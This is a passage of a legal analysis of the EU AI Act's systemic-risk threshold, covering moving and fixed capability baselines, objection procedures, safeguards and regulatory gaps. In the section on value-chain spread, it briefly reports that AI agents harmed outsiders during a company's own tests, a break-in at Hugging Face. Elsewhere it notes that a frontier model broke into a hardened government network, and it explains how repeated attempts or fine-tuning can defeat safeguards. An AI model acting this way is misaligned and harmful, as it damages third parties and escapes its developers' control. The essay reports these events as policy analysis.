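The capabilities of the latest models make a bar from 2024 look even less useful. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026 because the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. A bar set at the August 2024 level could not separate those models from much weaker ones.

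The moving reading is therefore the better interpretation of the threshold, and comparing models only at entry would answer most of the objections to it. If GPT-4o started in the tier, it would stay there, and its provider would still have to maintain it. But a 2024 model could then have heavier duties than a better model from 2026. Equal treatment is a general principle of EU law, so the older model's provider would have a serious argument before the Court.

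### Whether a recorded level keeps counting

The word "recorded" might offer another way to keep counting older levels of capability as high-impact. On a cumulative reading, a level counts from the time it has been recorded in a model that leads the field, and it continues to count after that. This reading is an inference from the wording, and neither the Commission nor Hacker and colleagues propose it.

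The idea has some appeal because test results outlast the models that produced them. If a company withdrew the world's most advanced model, it would be odd for the threshold to fall and weaker models to enter the tier as a result. The word "recorded" is a reason to keep the withdrawn model in the comparison.

The cumulative reading has no starting point. A new model would qualify by matching any past leader, and the oldest is the easiest to match. OpenAI's GPT-3 led the field in 2020, so almost every general-purpose model now on the market would have high-impact capabilities. Avoiding this would require a later starting date. If that date were August 2024, the weakest leaders of that month would permanently set the threshold, making the cumulative reading equivalent to the fixed one.

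"Recorded" more naturally refers to how people know what the leading models can do than to a permanent register of past achievements. The German and Spanish words for it do not suggest such a register either.

### How a danger can lose its status by spreading

A risk can drop out of the rules without becoming any smaller when a model falls behind the frontier or when the danger spreads to other models. These two cases are easy to confuse, but the risk drops out for a different reason in each.

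| | A model falls behind | A danger spreads |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Better models appear | Weaker models become able to cause the same harm |
| Definition at issue | High-impact capabilities, Article 3(64) | Systemic risk, Article 3(65) |
| Model affected | The one that rivals have overtaken | Any model in the tier, including the best |
| What the provider may stop doing | All systemic-risk work on that model | Work on that one risk |

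Hacker and colleagues' "moving target problem" concerns models that fall behind. The problem of spreading follows from their own level reading, under which a risk is not systemic if it is roughly the same in weaker models, however serious it is. Suppose a risk must be at least twice as large in the frontier model as in a typical weaker one to count as systemic. The invented figures show expected harm in millions of euros a year.

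| Year | Weaker model | Frontier model | Ratio | Specific to high-impact capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 50 | 110 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | No |

The two models together cause twice as much harm in year 3 as in year 1, and the frontier model causes more than in any earlier year. But the frontier model's provider no longer has to assess the risk, because other models now pose it too.

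This result makes some sense, because safeguards on the frontier model prevent less harm if a criminal can get nearly the same help from a weaker model. But the provider of the weaker model is not in the tier, so it has no duty to assess systemic risks either. As a result, no provider has to address the danger under Article 55 when it is most widespread. Signatories of the Code of Practice would still have to assess it if it were one of the Code's mandatory risks, but fraud is not one of them.

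On the category reading, the risk in the example would never have qualified, and on the presence reading, spreading makes no difference.

The fixed reading of the reference set prevents this loss of status. That may be the best argument for it, though Hacker and colleagues do not make it in their draft. The baseline for a risk has to be a model without high-impact capabilities. If the bar never rises, weaker models pass it one by one and can no longer serve as the baseline, so in year 3 the provider would still have to compare its frontier model with something like the weaker model of year 1. Comparing models only at entry does not prevent the loss, because although old models stay in the tier, new and weaker models remain below the rising bar and can still serve as the baseline.

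On the moving reading, the result also depends on whether abilities are assessed separately. Suppose a cheap model equals the frontier at hacking and is mediocre at everything else. If it is judged by its overall level, it has no high-impact capabilities, so it can be the baseline, and the risk from hacking is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities. If each ability is judged separately, the model has a high-impact capability in hacking and cannot be the baseline for that risk. A risk would then stop being specific only where weaker models do as much harm with less skill, for example because their fake bank emails are already convincing enough. But if every model on the market could hack equally well, there would be no baseline left, and hacking would raise the same difficulty as fluent text does on the presence reading.

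### How long a risk stays specific

Suppose the risk from frontier models doubles every *d* months, and weaker models follow the same path *L* months later. As long as this continues, the frontier risk is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the risk from weaker models. If the risk doubles every six months and weaker models are a year behind, the ratio is 4. If they are three months behind, the ratio is about 1.4, so the frontier risk would never pass a test that requires it to be twice the risk from weaker models, even though it was growing just as fast.

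If the risk stops growing at the frontier, the ratio falls to 1 after *L* months. So a danger can stay specific for years while weaker models keep catching up, as long as the frontier keeps moving. It stops being specific when the lag is short or when more capability no longer makes the harm much worse.

### The moving frontier in 2026

Leading models improved quickly in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, humans could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to results published by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the level "recorded" in a leading model can depend on which setup is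 counted.

Weaker models were catching up at the same time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and made its weights public on 4 November, so anyone can download and modify it. The Next Web reported that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The table applies the two readings to these events. It treats a single test as evidence of capability, although no single test would decide a model's classification.

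| Date in 2026 | Event | Moving reading | Fixed reading, from August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 | A model that scores 1% is level with the leaders on this test | The test does not help, because it has no scores from August 2024 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | A model's status may depend on what its rivals can do by then | Its status is the same as before |
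| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights become public | It is in the tier only if the leading group is wide enough | It is very probably in the tier |
| Later in November | Two leading models have scored 70.3% and 79% on ARC-AGI-3 | A model that scores 1% is far behind on this test | The leaders of March are still in the tier |

If the comparison is continuous, the models that led in March could have left the tier within eight months, whereas they stay in it if the comparison happens only at entry.

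A continuous comparison would also make enforcement harder. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. To fine a provider for neglecting a systemic risk in May, the Commission would first have to establish which models were the most advanced that month. According to Uuk, the AI Office presented an overview of new capabilities and incidents to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. But the Office does not appear to have published a list of the models it regards as the most advanced.

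The fixed reading has a measurement problem of its own. Many tests from 2024 no longer distinguish good models from excellent ones, because both score close to the maximum. Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 have no results from August 2024. A regulator could run the August 2024 models on ARC-AGI-3 if they were still available. But they would probably score close to zero, as the much newer models of March 2026 did, so almost any model would match them.

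The hacking scores show how quickly a baseline can change. A frontier model with a perfect score would do three times as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor, but only 1.23 times as well as K3.1 Pro. With K3.1 Pro as the baseline, no model, however dangerous, could meet a requirement to double the baseline's score on this test.

That does not prove that cyber offence is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities. Once weaker models score close to a test's maximum, the test can no longer measure how much better the best models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on this test does not show that it could break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have high-impact capabilities itself, which would rule it out as a baseline.

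Moonshot's precautions make the comparison harder still. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score from 90.5% to 81%. Users can't switch this precaution off the way they could a filter that blocks dangerous questions. But somebody who downloads the model could train it on the missing material, so 90.5% may be the better estimate of what it could do for a malicious user.

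By December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. If the lag is six months and the best open-weight model is the baseline, a risk at the frontier has to double at least every six months to stay twice as high as the baseline. Some hacking skills may be growing that fast, but discrimination and political persuasion seem much less likely to be.

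### If many models tie

Progress could also slow down until many models are equally good. If thirty models tie for the highest capabilities, all thirty match the most advanced and belong in the tier. The definition is therefore easy to apply to an exact tie, although Hacker and colleagues write that it becomes "entirely fuzzy" during such a plateau. The fixed reading also includes all thirty if the plateau is above its bar. The moving reading keeps the tier small only while a few models stay ahead of the rest, which weakens the argument from proportionality.

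Near-ties are harder. Suppose 21 models score 80%, 79%, 78% and so on down to 60% on a test with a margin of error of two points. No model is clearly worse than the one just above it, but the last is clearly worse than the first. The Commission would have to draw a line somewhere in the series, and any line would be arbitrary. It would have to defend a fixed line only once, but on the moving reading it might have to draw a new one after every release.

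Under the level reading, a plateau can also have the strange effect of making a risk specific again. In year 3 of the example, the frontier model causes 120 units of harm and the weaker model causes 100, so the risk is no longer specific. If the frontier then stands still and the weaker model catches up in year 4, also causing 120, the weaker model now has high-impact capabilities and cannot be the baseline. If the best remaining baseline is an old model that causes 10, the ratio jumps from 1.2 to 12, and the risk is specific again. The provider of the frontier model would have had the duty in year 2, lost it in year 3 and regained it in year 4, even though the risk from its model never fell.

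## What follows when the link is missing

If a provider shows that a risk, such as fraud, is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it can leave that risk out of its systemic-risk work. If it shows this for every risk the model poses, the model can lose its systemic-risk classification. The provider then has only the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model, and may also be exempt from most of the documentation duties if the model is open source.

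A provider draws up its own list of risks and can drop one without permission, and the Commission may discover the omission only when it asks to see the assessment. According to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and will use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Disputes over what "specific to" means may therefore end in private, without a decision that other providers can read.

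The definition also limits the Commission. Under *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, it can ask a provider to mitigate a risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A provider could reply that the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities and so is not a systemic risk. The same article lets the Commission have a model restricted or recalled where "necessary and appropriate", a condition that does not mention systemic risk. Read literally, the article sets a looser condition for restricting or recalling a model than for requesting mitigation, though a recall would be hard to justify for a fault that a filter could fix.

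### Objecting to a classification

Taking a whole model out of the tier requires a Commission decision. Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue for this when it notifies the Commission of the model. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since the Commission accepts that a model without them has no systemic risks. Or it can argue that the model has these capabilities but still presents no systemic risks. The Commission acknowledges in paragraph 33 of its guidelines that this second situation can occur.

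The provider has to supply the evidence. This can include forecasts from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. Under the guidelines, the provider should submit the information available at notification, but the AI Act Service Desk says the Commission may also consider information that arrives later. That could help a provider whose finished model turns out weaker than forecast. If the evidence is uncertain, the Commission's decision can set conditions for a future reassessment.

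Before rejecting an objection, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the provider's arguments. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision.

The heavier duties continue while the Commission considers the objection. If the Commission rejects it, it confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the capability condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Suppose a provider notifies on 10 January and the Commission accepts its arguments on 10 June. The provider has had the duties for five months, even though the Commission now agrees that the model does not belong in the tier. If an objection suspended the duties, any provider could gain time by filing a weak one while its model was already in use, though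 the rule seems harsh on a provider whose objection succeeds.

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Without the duty to notify again, an acceptance based on a weak early version of a model could also cover a much stronger version a year later, because the Commission treats both as the same model.

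### Reassessment after a designation

Article 52(5) gives the provider of a designated model a separate procedure.

| | Objection, Article 52(2) | Reassessment, Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A provider that notifies the Commission of its model | A provider whose model the Commission designated for equivalent capabilities or impact |
| When | With the notification | At least six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal |
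| What the provider must offer | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" | "Objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation |
| When the duties begin | When the model meets the capability condition | When the provider learns of the designation |

The word "new" excludes some good arguments from this procedure. The provider of Clerk, the hypothetical older model with 15,000 business customers, could point out that most of those customers had left. But it would have to go to court to argue that the Commission had misread "specific to" from the start, because that reason would have existed on the day of the designation.

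The Commission can also designate a model because its provider failed to notify. It does not extend the reassessment procedure to these providers, who may also be fined. The procedure does not cover a model that entered the systemic-risk tier by notification and later fell behind the most advanced models either. If the Commission rejected the provider's objection, the nearest equivalent may be any conditions for reassessment in that decision.

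### Whether safeguards count

Under paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot get its model out of the tier by pointing to existing or planned safeguards. The AI Act Service Desk gives the same answer slightly less firmly ("Generally, no"), explaining that a model with safeguards still presents "(acceptable) systemic risk". To succeed, a provider must show that the model would present no systemic risk even without safeguards.

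Hacker and colleagues start from the view that a model belongs in the tier only if it presents systemic risk. Otherwise, they say, all of the most advanced models would qualify, even one that does not truly exhibit systemic risk because it has, for example, "near-perfect guardrails". They mention guardrails only as an example in brackets and don't discuss paragraph 40 at this point. But the example follows from the Act's definition of risk, because a safeguard that makes harm very improbable also makes the risk very small.

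The wording of Article 52(2) gives their view some support. It concerns a model that "does not present" systemic risks, which is not obviously the same as a model that would present none if somebody removed its safeguards. It also refers to the model's "specific characteristics", and a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests could be one.

However, a near-perfect safeguard may protect less than it seems to. If it blocks 99.9% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. Attackers also find new methods, so somebody has to keep the safeguard up to date, and Article 55 requires the provider to do so. And the Commission could hardly verify that a safeguard was nearly perfect without the kind of testing the provider wanted to be released from. The Commission's position is therefore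 better for deciding which models belong in the tier.

It is harder to apply to measures that change what a model can do, such as Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines lists data curation among the things that may affect a model's capabilities, so the model's lower score on a hacking test could support an objection. But under paragraph 40, the same measure could count as a mitigation, which would make it irrelevant. The guidelines do not explain how to tell a change in capabilities from a mitigation. One possible test is how easily somebody could undo the measure.

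### High-impact capabilities without systemic risk

A provider that cannot rely on safeguards needs another reason why its frontier model presents no systemic risk. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the guidelines that a model may present no systemic risk "for other reasons", but gives no example. The conditions in Article 3(65) suggest three possible reasons.

The provider could argue that none of the model's risks is significantly greater than in weaker models. That would have to hold even for cyberattacks, for which the evidence of an increase is strongest. The argument is most plausible for a model that is excellent at law and languages but poor at programming and biology. But such a model might not match the frontier overall, since three of the six tests in the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues involve programming or software engineering.

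A provider with very few customers could argue that its model has no significant impact on the Union market. But the definition also counts foreseeable harm to safety and public security, which one malicious customer may be enough to cause. If the provider limits its customer numbers to prevent misuse, that limit is a safeguard, and paragraph 40 would exclude it.

The third argument is that harm from the model cannot spread along the value chain. A company could argue this if it uses its best model only internally and no other businesses build on it. According to the AI Act Service Desk, internal use can still count as placing a model on the market, for instance if it is essential to a service the company sells. This argument has the best basis in the Act's text, because the model has few or no downstream products through which harm could spread. But Ukrow wants the Commission to presume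 that effects can spread once the other conditions are met. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also showed that agents can harm outsiders during a company's own tests, so a court might be reluctant to excuse a provider on this ground.

### False statements by an ordinary chatbot

A harm that is not specific to high-impact capabilities can still fall under other EU rules. ChatGPT once wrongly connected a Norwegian man to the murder of a child. Hacker and colleagues call this a serious harm to an individual but say it may not be a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional. If a chatbot well behind the frontier invents a fraud conviction for a named person, the rules that apply depend mostly on where the false statement appears.

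The rules for high-risk AI systems can apply to software that employers use to screen job applicants. When they do, the software's provider must manage risks under Article 9, and Hacker and colleagues say this must include the risk of false statements. But according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties for recruitment and similar uses do not begin until 2 December 2027.

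Most chatbots fall outside the Act's lists of high-risk uses. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 could classify more of them as high-risk. Mayer Brown explains that, under the draft, a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. A provider could presumably avoid this by clearly excluding those uses in its instructions and marketing.

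The Act's prohibitions help very little here. They cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and a chatbot's accidental error would hardly count as either. Providers must also make sure that people know they are talking to an AI. This transparency duty may make people more sceptical of an answer, but it does not require the answer to be true.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further, but only for very large platforms and search engines. If such a search engine put the invented conviction in an AI-written summary, the company would have to cover errors like this in its systemic-risk assessment. Hacker and colleagues place false statements about people under the DSA's category of fundamental rights, and false statements about candidates or voting procedures under its category of elections. Neither category requires a comparison with the most advanced models.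 But if the same model produced the same sentence in a separate app, perhaps nobody would have to assess the risk.

The DSA's duties fall on the platform, which may not be able to retrain a model it buys from another company. For AI built into a very large platform, the EU's Digital Omnibus makes the platform's DSA assessment the starting point, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. A recital of the AI Act also presumes that the model duties are fulfilled in such cases, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform's assessment covers how AI errors and recommendation algorithms amplify each other.

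That leaves the chatbot in its own app. The person it names may have a claim under data protection or defamation law, but the AI Act does not oblige the provider to look for such errors in advance. Hacker and colleagues call this a regulatory gap. The legislators intended it to some extent. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that the Act would impose no duties for 85% of AI systems. But it published that proposal in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

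### The ban on sexual images without consent

Legislators closed a similar gap for sexual images by prohibiting the AI systems that produce them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained no such ban. The Council and Parliament added it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

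Under the European Union's text, a company may not market an AI system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Refusal training and output filters can therefore decide whether an image generator is legal, but they do not affect whether the underlying model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The two rules are compatible because the ban concerns whether a product is safe enough to sell, and the tier determines which providers have to keep checking.

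The ban applies to Grok even if the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities. But it covers only AI *systems*, and the Commission says that a model becomes a system only when further components are added, such as a user interface. The ban may therefore not cover someone who uploads only a model file adapted to depict a particular woman, though it would cover someone who sells an app built on that file. The ban on using such systems applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager makes an image of a classmate at home, only other laws can apply to the teenager, though the app's maker may still have broken the ban.

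### Separating systemic risks from duties

Legislators could continue to deal with harms one at a time, or they could adopt the proposal by Hacker and colleagues to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and state separately which models have duties. The DSA already separates the two in roughly this way, with one article setting the threshold of 45 million users and another listing the risks. The proposal would also delete the requirement that a systemic risk affect the Union market.

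This would remove providers' need for a weaker model as a baseline. A danger would keep its legal status even after it spread to weaker models, and the provider of a designated model like Clerk would know that it had to examine bias.

But the new definition alone would not impose duties on the provider of an ordinary chatbot, because a separate rule determines which models are covered. The table shows which harms a provider would have to assess, leaving designation aside and assuming that Clerk's training took fewer than 10^25 operations.

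| Harm | Present law, level reading | New definition, duties above 10^25 operations | New definition, duties above a user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with a widely used frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking with a frontier model that has few users | Yes | Yes | No |
| False statements by a widely used frontier model | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Bias in Clerk | No | No | Yes |

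Under the compute threshold, the reform would mainly give frontier developers more risks to assess. A threshold based on user numbers, like the DSA's, would cover Clerk but leave out a dangerous model with few customers. Covering both would require both thresholds, which would impose duties on more companies.

The main advantages of keeping the present link are that it limits the burden on providers and directs their attention to new dangers. A threshold for coverage can limit the number of companies just as well, but the link also limits how much each company has to do. Without it, the list of risks could become very long. Hacker and colleagues, for example, find that discrimination, false statements and environmental harm all qualify under their own, broader concept of systemic risk. They also cite critics who fear that systemic-risk duties may give only an appearance of control, and a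 longer list would make that more likely.

The argument about new dangers is the more convincing of the two. Before release, a frontier developer may be the only one able to study what its newest model can do. Researchers and regulators can study bias or false statements in models that have been in use for years, and they can rely on at least some other laws.

Still, this is a reason to prioritize new dangers, and a law can do that without excluding the others from the definition. It could require full evaluations for the four risks that the Code of Practice already makes mandatory, and a shorter assessment for serious harms that weaker models also cause. A provider could then spend most of its effort on cyberattacks and weapons, but could not ignore a large harm merely because older models cause it too.

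The Commission cannot make this change alone, because amending the definition would require new legislation.
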